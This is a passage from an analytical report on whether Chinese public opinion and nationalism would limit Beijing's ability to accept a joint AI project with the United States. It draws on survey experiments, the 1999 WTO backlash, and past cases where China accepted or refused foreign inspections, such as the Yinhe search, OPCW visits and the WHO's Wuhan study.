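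The propaganda lowered people's opinion of China and its government by 0.19 points on a scale with a range of five. The poem lowered it the most, by 0.31 points. But people who saw propaganda were less willing to protest against the government, by about 7 points on a scale of 0 to 100. Huang explains that a state able to force such material on everyone must be powerful, so even people who find it absurd conclude that protesting would be dangerous.

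If newspapers praised Xi's wisdom in admitting inspectors, the public might think less of him but still not protest, which would be enough for the leadership in the short run. Huang warns that such propaganda endangers a regime whose power later declines, because people keep their low opinion of it after they stop being afraid. It also encourages people to hide their real views (preference falsification), so leaders can't tell how much contempt the public feels.

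*Authoritarian Propaganda is Effective Across Political Contexts and Audiences*, a paper presented at a conference in April 2026, reanalyses many propaganda experiments. It concludes that propaganda improves people's view of a regime's performance and changes their views on policy, and that it works about equally well across a wide range of audiences. Huang's result can still be right, because he deliberately chose crude messages, and an average over many experiments can hide a few that backfire. But the reanalysis makes it unsafe to assume that Chinese citizens see through whatever their government tells them.

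Chinese leaders may be able to win public support for cooperation without changing how people feel about the other country. Quek and Chan (2025), in *Managing Nationalism*, tested ways in which the Chinese government tries to contain anti-foreign feeling. These methods made citizens more willing to cooperate with a foreign rival, though they didn't always change how people felt about it. They worked less well on highly patriotic people, unless those people could clearly see that the government was trying to persuade them. Committed patriots may take an obvious official appeal as an instruction and, because many of them want to be loyal, follow it.

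### Excuses and substitutes for toughness

The most direct test of how a Chinese leader could retreat is the 2015 survey experiment in Quek and Johnston's *Can China Back Down?* Chinese respondents read about a hypothetical conflict between China and Japan. Quek and Johnston measured how many people approved of a leader who made concessions, and used this as a baseline. They then tested whether approval changed when the leader conceded in one of five ways:

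- He pledged to use economic sanctions against Japan instead of force.
- He said that China was by nature a peaceful country.
- He pointed out how much a conflict would cost China's development.
- He accepted mediation by the United Nations.
- He backed down in the face of American military threats.

The first four raised approval above the baseline. American threats pushed it below the baseline, especially among nationalists and hawks.

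Sanctions give the public a substitute for force because they still hurt Japan. Appealing to China's peaceful identity lets people take pride in restraint. UN mediation may help because the leader then yields to an international body rather than to Japan. These are guesses about people's reasons, but the four successful approaches differ enough to suggest that a Chinese leader has several ways to make a retreat acceptable.

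Quek and Johnston conclude that, if public opinion does constrain Chinese leaders, American threats meant to force a concession could constrain them further. But *Untying Hands* (Quek 2022), which tested how one side in a dispute can make it easier for the other side's leader to back down, found that counterthreats could help, as could reassurance and appeals to shared norms. A threat may let a leader justify backing down as prudent. For American threats against China, however, Quek and Johnston's 2015 experiment is the closer evidence, and it suggests that threats could make backing down harder.

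Economic pressure may have a similar effect to military threats. Steinberg and Tan (2023), in *Public responses to foreign protectionism*, found that American trade barriers made Chinese citizens want to retaliate against the United States and reduced their support for trade in general. Parallel experiments on technology cooperation produced a matching result. American chip controls give China a reason to want a joint AI project, but they probably also make one harder to justify to the Chinese public.

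A leader can also just talk tough. *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises*, by Jessica Chen Weiss and Allan Dafoe (2019), reports two survey experiments on China's territorial and maritime disputes. One used a hypothetical scenario, and the other reminded people of selected recent events. Both tested how official statements affected approval of the government's performance.

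People disapproved more of inaction when the government had explicitly threatened to use force, which fits Li and Chen's finding that citizens dislike abandoned threats. But people approved of bluster, which is tough but vague official language that commits the government to no particular action. For example, a spokesman can please the public with almost no risk by saying that China will never tolerate provocation, because nobody can tell exactly when that promise has been broken, whereas promising to sink the next ship that enters Chinese waters creates a problem for leaders if they do nothing.

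Weiss and Dafoe also found that approval rose when the government justified restraint now by promising success later, and when official messages recalled the injustices China had suffered from foreign powers. The second result is rather surprising, since one might expect reminders of humiliation to make people less tolerant of restraint. Perhaps such reminders unite people behind the government, at least while they are answering a survey.

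Beijing could use all of this when it signed an AI agreement. Officials might denounce American attempts to dominate technology, recall the unequal treaties and say that China was accepting a smaller role now in order to lead later. Many Chinese citizens would probably approve. But members of Congress would also read these statements, and some would conclude that China was joining the project to learn from it and then overtake the United States.

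### Two governments that both claim to have won

Both governments could also try to present the same agreement as a victory. *Win-Win Deescalation* (2024), by Quek and John Koo, tested this in China during the trade war. Some ways of describing a settlement as a win made people more likely to see it as one and reduced disapproval of de-escalating. But if the United States claimed a win in the same terms, that could undermine the Chinese government's efforts, even if the United States was the side backing down.

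The 2025 talks in Geneva and London, which brought temporary relief from tariffs, gave both leaders an agreement they could boast about. Donald Trump presented it as a deal that benefited America. Liu (2025), in *China Is Winning Trump's Trade War*, writes that China saw it as evidence that it was winning, and that its government had been rallying the public against perceived foreign humiliation. However, a tariff truce is easier to describe as a draw than a treaty that gives one side 52 percent of the votes.

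The setting of the talks can also help. In *How to find a face-saving way out of the US-China trade war*, Kai He argues that people may see any one-sided gesture as capitulation. He proposes that Beijing publicly invite the Americans to negotiate in China, or that a neutral country such as Malaysia arrange a meeting at a regional summit. Either would let Chinese leaders start talking without seeming to go to Washington to ask for terms. His proposal is untested, but it is consistent with the effect of UN mediation in Quek and Johnston's experiment.

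### Terms that foreigners publish and inspectors whom people see

The leadership can most easily prevent a backlash over a concession that only it knows about, but the United States would also know what China had conceded in an AI agreement. An American president would have to persuade Congress that China couldn't cheat, and the obvious way to do that is to describe the inspections in detail. Washington has published Chinese concessions before, as it did with China's trade offer in 1999. Even if the two governments agreed to keep the terms secret, American officials might leak them.

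Chinese censors could block foreign reports of a joint project with the United States, but some people would still read them. According to *The Art of Storytelling in Authoritarian Regimes* (2025), a study of state narratives on Chinese social media, what the state says about an event depends mainly on whether citizens can check the official account against other sources and whether the event helps or threatens the regime. Official claims about a joint project would be fairly easy to check, since the US government would be describing the same agreement in public. A flat denial would therefore be risky, and Beijing would be safer admitting the agreement and arguing about what it meant.

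Inspectors are also hard to hide. They need visas, drivers and interpreters, and the engineers they interview can tell relatives or send messages. As an invented example, suppose each person who knows about the visits has a 1 in 1,000 chance of revealing them in a given year, and that they decide independently. If 500 people know, the chance that at least one talks is 1 − 0.999^500, or about 39 percent. If 5,000 people know, it is more than 99 percent. Censors might catch the first leak before it spreads, but secrecy gets harder with every site inspectors visit because more people know.

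A leak could do more harm than an announcement. If the public first learns of inspectors from a photograph of foreigners outside a data centre, the government loses the chance to explain the inspections first and looks as if it had something to hide. Quek and Johnston's respondents heard the leader's justification together with the concession. People who have already been angry for a day before hearing it might be harder to calm.

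### Old speeches and new slogans

Critics of a deal could quote the party's boast of having ended foreign supervision. They could also quote state media, which built support for a hard line during the trade war by comparing the dispute with the Opium War and the Korean War.

The best evidence on how a sudden reversal affects opinion comes from the end of China's "zero-COVID" policy. In November 2022, state media were still defending lockdowns. Protests followed, and in early December the government dropped nearly all restrictions. That month, Yang and Zhu showed 3,314 people excerpts from real Xinhua reports (*Twisted tongue*, 2025). Some saw only the new message in favour of reopening, while others saw the old message and then the new one. A control group read about the moon and planets.

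The messages that gave scientific reasons backfired when people saw both versions, lowering ratings of the government's handling of COVID by 0.16 points on a seven-point scale relative to the control group. When one expert says in November that the virus is deadly and another says in December that it resembles flu, both are less convincing. So if Beijing called foreign inspections a grave security risk for years and then called them safe, reminding people of both claims could damage its reputation for competence.

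But 0.16 points is a small drop, and seeing only the scientific case for reopening raised people's stated support for it by 0.25 points. Yang and Zhu point out that some of them may have favoured reopening all along and now felt safe saying so. Reopening was also a relief to people who had lived under lockdown, whereas few would be relieved to see foreign inspectors. A reversal on inspections would probably be harder to sell than the COVID results suggest.

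Yang and Zhu also tested commanding slogans in place of scientific arguments. People who saw contradictory slogans became 0.23 points less willing to protest against a local lockdown, perhaps because a government that can reverse itself so bluntly looks very strong. People who saw only the reopening slogans did not become clearly less willing to protest, but they became 0.24 points more likely to think that the state would see such a protest as rightful. They had learned from the slogans what the central government wanted, which gave them grounds to resist local officials who hadn't yet adopted the new policy.

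Nationalists could use official language to attack Xi's policy. If the party keeps saying that sovereignty is sacred, a blogger can accuse a provincial official of betraying the party by letting inspectors into a data centre. This is safer for the blogger than criticising Xi, and censors would have to delete posts that repeat the party's own slogans.

### Nationalists who outdo the state

Online nationalists also have their own reasons to go further than the government. Readers have no reason to follow a blogger who only repeats the *People's Daily*, but calling the foreign ministry weak may attract a large audience. Stevens writes that the Chinese state has encouraged online nationalism, partly because people who can't vote need somewhere to direct their anger about everyday life. So if censors silenced nationalists every time Beijing wanted to compromise, some of that anger might turn on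 the government.

Quek and Chan's results suggest that official persuasion has the most trouble reaching the people most likely to protest, online or in the streets. Survey averages can hide this problem. A campaign that wins over 70 percent of the public has succeeded by most measures, but the remaining 30 percent may include nearly everyone who would have protested. The leadership would still have to deal with them through censorship, warnings and police.

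Leaders who use force to stop a backlash depend on the people who carry it out. *Managing Hypernationalism* (Sheng 2021) examines 47 cases between 1815 and 2010 in which a government wanted to make concessions to another country but faced nationalist opposition at home. In democracies, where nationalists threaten leaders mainly through elections, success depended on whether the press supported the government. In autocracies, where nationalists turn to strikes and street protests, it depended on the army's support.

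One of Sheng's two Chinese cases is the North China crisis of 1935–37, when the Nationalist leader Chiang Kai-shek was trying to avoid a full war with Japan. In December 1936, two of his generals kidnapped him in Xi'an to make him stop fighting the Communists and resist the Japanese. A newspaper campaign would not have helped him much. Generals may also choose the side they think is likely to win, so their support could be partly a result of a leader's success as well as a cause of it.

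Xi has far more control over his army than Chiang had, but in a crisis over an AI agreement he would need soldiers whose commanders might dislike the inspectors too.

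## Whether public opinion changes Chinese foreign policy

Even if Chinese leaders could calm a backlash, they might prefer to avoid one by taking a tougher line. Outsiders struggle to tell when this happens, because they rarely know what the leaders wanted to do before considering public opinion.

### Why influence is hard to prove

Suppose Chinese internet users spend a week demanding action against Japan, and Beijing then sends patrol ships to the disputed islands. The leaders may have sent the ships because the public demanded it, or they may have wanted to send them anyway for military or legal reasons. They may also have stirred up the anger themselves so that Japan would take the ships more seriously. A newspaper reader abroad would see much the same events in all three cases.

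In the 2021 case studies that include Scarborough Shoal, Chubb concludes that public opinion influenced a policy only if there is some reason to think that the leaders, or at least someone with a say in the decision, wanted a softer policy than the public did, even if the policy was popular. The same standard applies to claims that the public stopped Beijing from doing something. For example, the Chinese public would probably not forgive the party for letting Taiwan become independent, but this constrains policy only if someone in power would otherwise have allowed it.

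Knowing whether public anger came before or after a policy helps a little in judging whether the public drove it. As an invented example, suppose an analyst starts out thinking that three explanations are equally likely: the public drove the policy, leaders would have acted anyway, or leaders stirred up anger to support the policy. Suppose also that anger comes before the policy 90 percent of the time in the first case, 50 percent in the second, and 20 percent in the third. If the anger came first, the chance that the public drove the policy rises from 33 to 56 percent, which leaves the question open. If it came second, the chance falls to 7 percent, which nearly rules out public influence. Even late anger is not conclusive, though, since leaders may toughen a policy early because they expect the public to get angry.

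Leaders also have a reason to exaggerate how much the public limits them. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that a negotiator gains power by showing that he cannot give way. For example, Beijing might be willing to accept 30 percent of the votes in a joint AI project. If it persuades Washington that the Chinese public would reject anything less than 45 percent, Washington may offer 45. Beijing would gain from making this claim whether or not it was true, so Washington has good reason to doubt it.

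The Asia Society's *Future Crises in the Indo-Pacific* (Chubb, 2023) describes a standoff in 2017, when Indian troops blocked Chinese road-building on land that China and Bhutan both claim. Over 72 days, Beijing issued more than 20 official statements, and its propaganda outlets warned that "the public's patience is running short". The standoff then ended without a war, so the propaganda had overstated either the public's impatience or the government's difficulty in ignoring it.

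What Washington should offer depends on whether public opinion constrains Xi. If he wants a deal but fears the public's reaction, reciprocal inspections or a neutral host might make it acceptable. If he dislikes the terms himself, making them look better to the public won't help much.

### Insecure leaders and waves of anger

Susan Shirk, a political scientist who worked on China policy at the US State Department in the late 1990s, made one of the best-known arguments that public opinion matters. Her book *China: Fragile Superpower* (2007) argues that China's leaders look strong abroad but feel insecure at home. According to Chubb's summary, Shirk thinks their fear of nationalist criticism often prevents pragmatic policies towards Japan, including in the East China Sea. Thomas Christensen, another scholar who served at the State Department, summed up a related idea about the Chinese Communist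 Party (CCP): "Since the CCP is no longer communist, it must be even more Chinese."

Insecurity explains why leaders would care about public opinion, but not how they would respond. An insecure government may give the public what it wants, or it may send more police and delete more posts. Shirk was also writing about the leadership of the early 2000s, which shared power much more than Xi's does.

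James Reilly's *Strong Society, Smart State* (2012) gives a more exact account of when anger affects policy. It covers China's policy towards Japan from 1980 to 2010, concentrating on a wave of anti-Japanese feeling in the early 2000s. Reilly argues that the state is slower to stop a spontaneous campaign when officials disagree among themselves. Once the campaign has grown, it strengthens hardliners in internal debates, and other officials toughen their positions to avoid being called soft. In Reilly's account, the wave disrupted diplomatic talks and economic cooperation with Japan. The leadership then curbed the protests and cooled the public mood.

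On this account, the public had real but temporary influence. A deal that nationalists hated might stall for a year or two and then go ahead once the leadership had united.

Other scholars Chubb cites also think public opinion matters most when it is useful to someone in the system. Joseph Fewsmith and Stanley Rosen argued that it has the most effect when it matches the concerns or interests of people higher up. Linda Jakobson reports that a nationalistic atmosphere has given maritime security agencies political cover to stretch their mandates in the South China Sea. If officials use public anger mainly against each other, it should matter less under Xi, who dominates them all.

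### Crises that the public can see

Public anger may also depend on how much people know. In a 2025 master's thesis at Duke University, *How Crisis Visibility Conditions Public Opinion Influence on Foreign Policy*, Yuxiang Chen compared three crises that differed in visibility. In 2014, China moved an oil rig into waters that Vietnam also claims, and most Chinese people heard little about it. The other two, which Chen classes as highly visible, were the border conflict with India in 2020–21 and the August 2022 visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives.

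Chen studied reactions on Weibo using sentiment analysis, which estimates the emotional tone of large numbers of texts. Negative nationalist feeling grew most in the two visible crises, particularly under posts by nationalist bloggers rather than state media. The Chinese government escalated in both visible crises and held back in the third. Chen concludes that a crisis's visibility predicts policy change better than its severity or domestic political timing.

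Pelosi's visit to Taiwan was an extremely visible crisis. Chinese officials and propaganda outlets had warned against it for months, and a state tabloid editor had raised the possibility of shooting down her plane. Chubb and his co-authors recount that her flight became the most watched in the history of flight-tracking websites. After she left, China fired dozens of ballistic missiles into the sea around Taiwan and simulated a blockade. But the Chinese military did not attack the plane, so even this much attention did not lead Beijing to go as far as the editor had suggested.

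It is hard to isolate the effect of visibility from three cases that also differed in other ways. Taiwan matters far more to Beijing than one oil rig does, and soldiers died in the clashes with India. Beijing also partly chooses how visible a crisis is. Its censors kept the oil rig out of the headlines, so the government may have limited visibility because it already wanted restraint.

Whether the Indian case counts as highly visible may also depend on which months one looks at. According to the Asia Society report, Beijing tried to minimise public knowledge of the 2020 clashes and waited until February 2021 to name the four soldiers it said had died.

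### Nine disputes at sea

The 2014 oil rig is also one of nine cases that Chubb uses to test whether popular nationalism drove China's growing assertiveness at sea from 2006 onwards. Chubb compared the timing of China's actions with official statements, state media coverage and searches on Baidu, and looked for evidence of three ways in which public opinion might matter:

- Leaders might act to please the public, in which case they should publicise what they did and take credit for it.
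- Rival officials might use public opinion against each other, in which case policy should toughen during power struggles, and state media might contradict each other.
- Leaders might use public anger as a diplomatic tool, in which case it should surge after the policy changes, and officials should draw foreigners' attention to it.

Chubb found that popular nationalism was not a significant cause in most cases. In 2007, for example, Chinese patrol ships repeatedly rammed Vietnamese vessels that were blocking an oil survey near the Paracel Islands. Nationalists would probably have welcomed the footage, but the government didn't reveal the incident until a state television documentary six years later.

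Beijing did not try to take credit for the 2014 rig either. On 7 May, as ships collided around it, propaganda officials ordered websites to delete reports of the clashes. Anti-Chinese riots then broke out in Vietnam and killed four Chinese citizens. Censors kept the story off the front pages of the main news sites but did not ban it, since a complete blackout might have caused panic among people with relatives in Vietnam. On Baidu's index, weekly average searches for "South China Sea" peaked at just under 2,000, compared with more than 10,000 during the Scarborough Shoal standoff two years earlier.

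In July, China ended the confrontation by withdrawing the rig a month ahead of schedule, even though Chinese citizens had died. This apparently caused little trouble at home, but few people in China had been following the dispute. The case is therefore better evidence that Beijing can hide a retreat than that it can survive a public one.

Chubb thinks public influence is plausible in three of the nine cases, though the evidence is not conclusive in any of them. In fishing clashes with Indonesia between 2010 and 2016, officials may have used media attention to win more authority or money for maritime law enforcement. Before the Scarborough Shoal standoff, the government had followed a moderate line for several months while tensions rose within the elite. Accumulated criticism may have encouraged it to respond harshly, although most of the anger over the shoal came later. In August 2012, Beijing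 drew public attention to the Senkaku or Diaoyu Islands to discourage Japan from buying them. When Japan bought them anyway, Beijing had to deal with the anger it had encouraged.

China had other reasons to act in all nine cases. It had acquired more and better ships, it wanted the oil and fish, and it feared losing its claims if it didn't enforce them. Chubb (2019), in *Assessing public opinion's influence on foreign policy*, had already concluded from five cases that popular nationalism had little to do with China's assertive turn at sea.

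This is strong evidence that public opinion did not cause the Chinese ships' assertive actions, but much weaker evidence about whether it stops leaders from making concessions. All nine cases involve assertive actions, and a concession that leaders rejected in advance leaves no incident to study. Chubb also limits the conclusion to the conduct of ships in disputed areas, and writes that public opinion may well have affected China's diplomacy, its use of economic coercion and its cancellation of cooperative projects.

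The 2008 agreement with Japan to develop resources in the East China Sea was a project of this kind. In September 2010, after Japan arrested the fishing captain, China postponed talks on implementing the agreement, and most of it has still not been carried out. Public anger may have made it too unpopular to revive, or Chinese leaders may have lost interest and welcomed an excuse not to proceed.

Chubb's more plausible cases of public influence mostly involved the detention of Chinese fishermen. The public may therefore have more influence when a dispute involves individual Chinese people rather than an oil survey or a legal claim. Chubb advises governments to settle incidents involving individuals quickly and out of public view.

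### Does Xi follow nationalists or lead them?

Much of the evidence for public influence comes from before Xi took power, and some analysts think he leads Chinese nationalism more than he follows it. Kevin Rudd, a former Australian prime minister and a scholar of China, argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2022 that Xi's ideology has moved China's foreign policy towards the nationalist right. Chubb considers whether China's pressure on a Philippine outpost at Second Thomas Shoal in 2013–14 similarly reflected Xi's own hawkish preferences, since it began several months after he became party leader.

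If Xi and the nationalists usually want the same thing, public opinion will rarely constrain him. The Asia Society report recommends asking Chinese officials who say it does constrain him for examples of concessions Xi wanted to make but couldn't, and for evidence that he would have preferred a different path. It's hard to think of a well-documented case. That may be because there are none, or because Xi's private preferences are well hidden.

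A leader with strong nationalist credentials may find it easier to compromise. When Richard Nixon went to Beijing in 1972, his long record as an anti-communist made it hard for critics to call him soft on communism. Xi Jinping's nationalist record might protect him in the same way, but only if he wanted a deal.

### What makes local officials respond

The evidence that public pressure affects Chinese officials is much better for domestic matters. In a field experiment published in 2016, Jidong Chen, Jennifer Pan and Yiqing Xu posted requests for help on the websites of Chinese county governments. Each message asked about applying for Dibao, a minimum income benefit that every county has to offer. The researchers randomly chose which of four versions each county received. One contained only the request. The others added that people might take collective action if the government didn't help,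 that the writer might complain to higher officials, or that the writer was a loyal party member.

The researchers managed to post requests in 2,103 counties. According to a replication by Jinwen Wu, about 32 percent of the counties that received the plain request replied. Threatening collective action raised the reply rate by 10 percentage points, and threatening to complain to superiors raised it by 8. Claiming party loyalty raised it by only 4 points, which could easily be due to chance. Officials who faced the threat of collective action were also more likely to give full instructions on how to apply.

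The experiment shows that a hint of unrest can change what Chinese officials do, even when it comes from one unknown person online. But replying to a question about benefits takes a county almost no effort, and the letter-writer was asking officials to offer a programme that central policy already required. A nationalist who opposes a treaty is instead asking Beijing to change its own policy.

County officials' superiors also judge them on how well they keep order, so both threats endangered their careers. Xi has no superior to receive complaints about him. He might still fear unrest, but he can order police across the country to prevent it, which a county official cannot do. No foreign government loses anything when a county helps one applicant, but a foreign policy that satisfies Chinese nationalists may prevent an agreement Beijing wants.

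### How central an issue is, and who disagrees about it

Public pressure may also matter more on some foreign policy issues than on others. In *Domestic Politics, China's Rise, and the Future of the Liberal International Order* (2021), Jessica Chen Weiss and Jeremy Wallace propose comparing issues by their centrality and heterogeneity. Centrality is how much an issue matters to the regime's survival. Heterogeneity is how much domestic groups, such as ministries, provinces, companies and the public, disagree about it.

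Cooperation is hardest on issues central to the regime's survival. Territorial sovereignty is one, because the party has staked its reputation on recovering Taiwan and few people in China openly disagree with that aim. Foreign pressure is therefore unlikely to achieve much. Control of the internet is another, since uncensored discussion could threaten the party directly. Arms control and humanitarian intervention have generally mattered less to the party's survival, so Beijing has had more room to consider its reputation abroad.

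Where domestic groups are divided, their disagreements shape what the state can promise and carry out. On climate change, for example, coal-producing provinces and heavy industry have resisted limits that makers of solar panels and residents of smoggy cities might welcome. Beijing can sign an agreement that local officials then don't enforce. But division also gives foreigners potential allies inside China, which they lack on the issue of Taiwan.

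An issue can become more central to domestic politics without making cooperation harder. Smog over Chinese cities turned pollution into a political problem for the party in the early 2010s, which gave leaders a domestic reason to burn less coal, as foreign governments wanted them to. Cooperation therefore also depends on whether an agreement would help or endanger the regime.

Trade is central for the party because economic growth supports its claim to rule, but opening the market helps some Chinese industries and hurts others. China's negotiations to join the WTO divided its leaders for this reason, and led to the clearest case of an elite backlash against a concession to the United States.

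### Zhu Rongji's offer

In April 1999, Premier Zhu Rongji travelled to Washington and offered more than many Americans had expected. China would cut tariffs, import more American farm products, and open industries such as telecommunications and insurance to foreign companies. Jiang Zemin, the party leader and Zhu's superior, had supported the trip. But President Bill Clinton declined to sign the agreement because he feared that Congress would reject it. His trade negotiators then published a 17-page list of the concessions they said China had made.

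Zhu now had to defend the concessions without having secured an agreement. Chinese officials denied having agreed to everything on the list, but ministries and state companies could read exactly what they stood to lose. Critics called Zhu a traitor and compared the list to the Twenty-One Demands, Japan's 1915 attempt to gain control over much of China. Wu Jichuan, the telecommunications minister, reportedly offered to resign.

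Clinton soon regretted his decision and telephoned Zhu, but they did not reach an agreement before Zhu left the United States. Beijing suspended the talks after the Belgrade embassy bombing in May. Negotiations resumed after Clinton met Jiang in New Zealand in September. Zhu joined the final negotiations himself, and the two governments signed an agreement in Beijing on 15 November.

The final agreement kept most of the April offer. One change was in telecommunications, where the American list would have let foreigners own 51 percent of some businesses and the final agreement limited them to 50 percent. That one-point difference had symbolic value because it denied foreigners a majority. China joined the WTO in December 2001, and Zhu served as premier until 2003.

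The backlash helped delay the agreement by seven months but didn't stop it. Zhu's critics were only partly responsible for the delay, since Clinton had turned down the offer in April and the embassy bombing would probably have interrupted any negotiations. A delay can still prevent an agreement if the American government changes or another crisis begins before both sides sign.

Zhu's critics were mostly defending their own industries and authority, and used patriotism as a respectable way to do it. This fits Fewsmith and Rosen's argument that public opinion matters most when it serves people higher up. Zhu had not publicly vowed to refuse these terms, so the criticism he faced was a concession cost rather than an audience cost. Critics also targeted Zhu more than Jiang. A top leader who sends a subordinate to negotiate can let the subordinate take the blame, and can still revive the agreement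 later.

The agreement survived partly because Jiang and Zhu thought China needed it. WTO membership promised more exports and investment, and gave China a formal vote like any other member's. Leaders might not defend a deal for as long if it offered less and openly ranked China below the United States. On the other hand, Jiang had to manage colleagues who were far more independent than Xi's are.

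### Whether foreigners believe the constraint

Americans could see Zhu's troubles, but foreigners usually have much less evidence when a Chinese official says the public won't accept something. Chubb (2024), in *Chinese Nationalism, PRC Resolve, and Crisis Escalation*, tested how experts react when the Chinese public becomes involved in a dispute. In late 2023 and early 2024, 799 international affairs experts in nine countries, including the United States, Japan, Taiwan and India, judged a hypothetical crisis between China and their own country. They judged it first when the two governments were handling it in private, and again after learning that Beijing had made a public threat, led a wave of online outrage and allowed street demonstrations.

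A large majority of the experts treated Chinese public opinion as significant. After Beijing went public, they generally thought China was more likely to use force, impose economic punishment and refuse to back down. The American experts had been the most confident that China would back down in private. Once the public was involved, the American, British and Australian experts were more likely than the others to raise their estimates of China's resolve.

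The experts may have changed their estimates because they thought public opinion constrained Beijing, or because they thought a government willing to stir up its public had already chosen confrontation. The new estimates did not make them more willing to compromise, and more of them moved towards approving a military response and standing firm against economic punishment than towards caution. Experts who spoke Chinese favoured tougher policies to begin with, but seemed less easily provoked by the publicity.

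Ordinary people are more divided. The Asia Society report describes a similar experiment in 2022 with 10,852 people in 11 countries. When Beijing made the crisis public, 43 percent raised their estimate of China's resolve and 39 percent lowered it. Street protests helped convince people that China wouldn't back down, but not that it would fight. Australians, New Zealanders and South Koreans apparently saw the protests as a way for Beijing to release pressure. Vietnamese respondents took online anger as a sign that China was less likely to use force, perhaps because they know from their own country how a communist party can manage the internet.

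Both of Chubb's surveys asked people the same questions before and after they received the new information, but neither had a comparison group that answered twice without it. Some people may have changed their answers because they assumed the researchers expected them to. The surveys also concerned military crises in which China was making threats, rather than negotiations in which it refused terms. In a negotiation, disbelief could hurt both sides. If Xi really couldn't accept foreign inspectors, but American officials took his refusal for a bargaining tactic, they might keep insisting on inspections until the talks collapsed.

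## When China accepted or refused foreign inspectors and junior roles

Chinese officials' claims about what the public will accept are hard to check, but Beijing's past decisions are on record. It has let foreigners search a Chinese ship, inspect hundreds of chemical plants and read Chinese auditors' files. It has refused a World Health Organization (WHO) investigation and a joint submarine fleet with the Soviet Union. It celebrated a 1 percent share of one international science project and lost interest in another when its partners excluded it from the most sensitive parts.

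### The search of the *Yinhe*

In July 1993, American intelligence agencies became convinced that a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, was carrying ingredients for mustard gas and nerve gas to Iran. The United States had no legal right to board the ship on the high seas, so American warships and planes followed it to the Persian Gulf, where several states refused to let it dock. Washington pressed Beijing to allow a search.

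Beijing at first refused to allow an inspection of the *Yinhe*. John Tkacik, then a China analyst at the State Department, recalls in *Spy vs Spy* (van Heijst 2018) that Chinese officials called it a sovereign ship and said their word should be enough. But the ship was running short of water and fuel, and the Chinese government had investigated the cargo and found no banned chemicals. The Independent reported that President Jiang Zemin repeated this finding to members of the US Congress and that China offered to allow a check of the cargo at Dubai.

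The two governments settled on the Saudi port of Dammam, where Saudi officials would lead the inspection and American experts would help. American officials avoided calling this a "deal", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Saudis May Inspect Chinese Cargo Due in Iran* (1993), apparently because Beijing held that Chinese shipping was its own affair and not open to negotiation. The search covered about 600 containers and found neither chemical, as the State Department admitted in the Los Angeles Times' *No Chemicals on Chinese Vessel, State Dept. Says*. Tkacik remembers that the container the Americans most suspected held toys and ballpoint pens.

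Beijing demanded a public apology and $13 million, and the *People's Daily* attacked Washington in a front-page editorial. The Americans called the incident "unfortunate" but did not apologise. Anti-American feeling grew in China, and for years Chinese writers cited the search as an example of American bullying. Some of the criticism was aimed at Jiang, whom hardliners and some military officers considered too weak.

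Public opinion probably didn't decide the outcome. China had publicized the dispute itself, which a government worried about its citizens' anger would have had reason to avoid. It also had a lot to gain from a search that found nothing. The International Olympic Committee was due to choose the host of the 2000 Games on 23 September, and Washington had just imposed sanctions over missile parts that China had allegedly sold to Pakistan. The Los Angeles Times' *China Asks U.S. Apology, Damages for Search of Ship* describes Chinese officials using the failed search to argue that American intelligence was wrong about the missiles too.

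Still, the attacks on Jiang suggest that some of the elite disliked even a search that proved China right. The attacks would presumably have been much harsher if the inspectors had found the chemicals.

### Routine chemical inspections

The *Yinhe* search was a single event under heavy pressure, but foreign inspectors have visited Chinese chemical plants regularly since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sends them to check that member states comply with the treaty's ban on chemical weapons. They had carried out 710 inspections in China by March 2025, according to *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. A government white paper from November 2025, posted on the ministry's website, says China has received more of these inspections than any other member.

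Chinese officials treat OPCW inspections as routine administration. A national office organises them, and provinces with large chemical industries have offices down to county level. China's 2016 report on implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention, *中国履行《禁止化学武器公约》报告(2016)*, available on the Chinese platform QQ, lists 39 inspections that year. It also describes a rehearsal in Xinjiang in which people playing the inspectors spoke English and followed the OPCW's procedure.

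Nationalists do not seem to have made an issue of any of this, and officials boast about it abroad. In *Statement by Ambassador TAN Jian, Head of the Chinese Delegation*, Tan (2025) told the OPCW's executive council that China had received more than 500 inspections of its industry and was carrying out the treaty in an "exemplary manner". Few Chinese citizens have probably heard of the inspections, but that can't fully explain the lack of objections, because a government that expected objections would be unlikely to advertise the inspections.

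Chinese leaders can easily defend the terms of the Chemical Weapons Convention to nationalists. Every member has the same obligations, so OPCW inspectors also visit American plants. Nationalists also see some of the inspections in China as supervision of Japan, whose army left large numbers of chemical weapons there at the end of the Second World War. The treaty requires Japan to destroy these weapons under international supervision, and 107 of the 467 inspections in China up to the end of 2016 concerned them. In March 2026, the Chinese delegation to the OPCW (2026) asked for stronger monitoring and verification of their destruction.

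Membership also has commercial value because the treaty restricts trade in some chemicals with non-members. China has used its seat to argue for fewer limits on developing countries' access to chemical materials and technology, according to the white paper's text in China Daily.

Beijing is much less welcoming when inspectors might assign blame or approach its nuclear forces. Tan said the OPCW's Investigation and Identification Team, which tries to identify who carried out chemical attacks in Syria, exceeds what the treaty allows. The white paper supports a binding verification system for biological weapons but says nuclear transparency should be voluntary and suit each country's conditions.

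China has nevertheless accepted some continuous monitoring for nuclear tests. Between December 2016 and August 2025, the organisation that is preparing to enforce the nuclear test ban treaty certified six stations in China that measure radioactive particles, ground tremors and low-frequency sound. The stations monitor for tests anywhere in the world, not just in China.

### The WHO's second visit to Wuhan

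In early 2021, an international team visited Wuhan for the first phase of a study of the origins of COVID-19. The WHO and China set up this phase as a joint study with 17 foreign and 17 Chinese experts. Their report in March called a laboratory accident extremely unlikely, but the WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said the question needed more investigation.

On 16 July 2021 the WHO proposed a second phase of its investigation into the origins of Covid, which would include audits of laboratories and markets in Wuhan. Six days later Zeng Yixin, deputy director of China's National Health Commission, rejected it at a televised press conference. He said it was "impossible" for China to accept a plan that defied science, and that he was shocked that it included the possibility of a laboratory leak, according to Caixin's *China Rejects WHO Plan to Reinvestigate Covid Lab-Leak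 Theory* (2021).

China still supported some further research. Global Times reported that Zeng proposed a second phase that would build on the joint study and cover many more places around the world. China Daily (2021) added that officials wanted to keep the first phase's cooperative approach and focus on animals. This plan would have made China one of several countries under study, with its own scientists as partners, whereas the WHO's plan would have had outsiders audit Chinese laboratories on suspicion of having started the pandemic.

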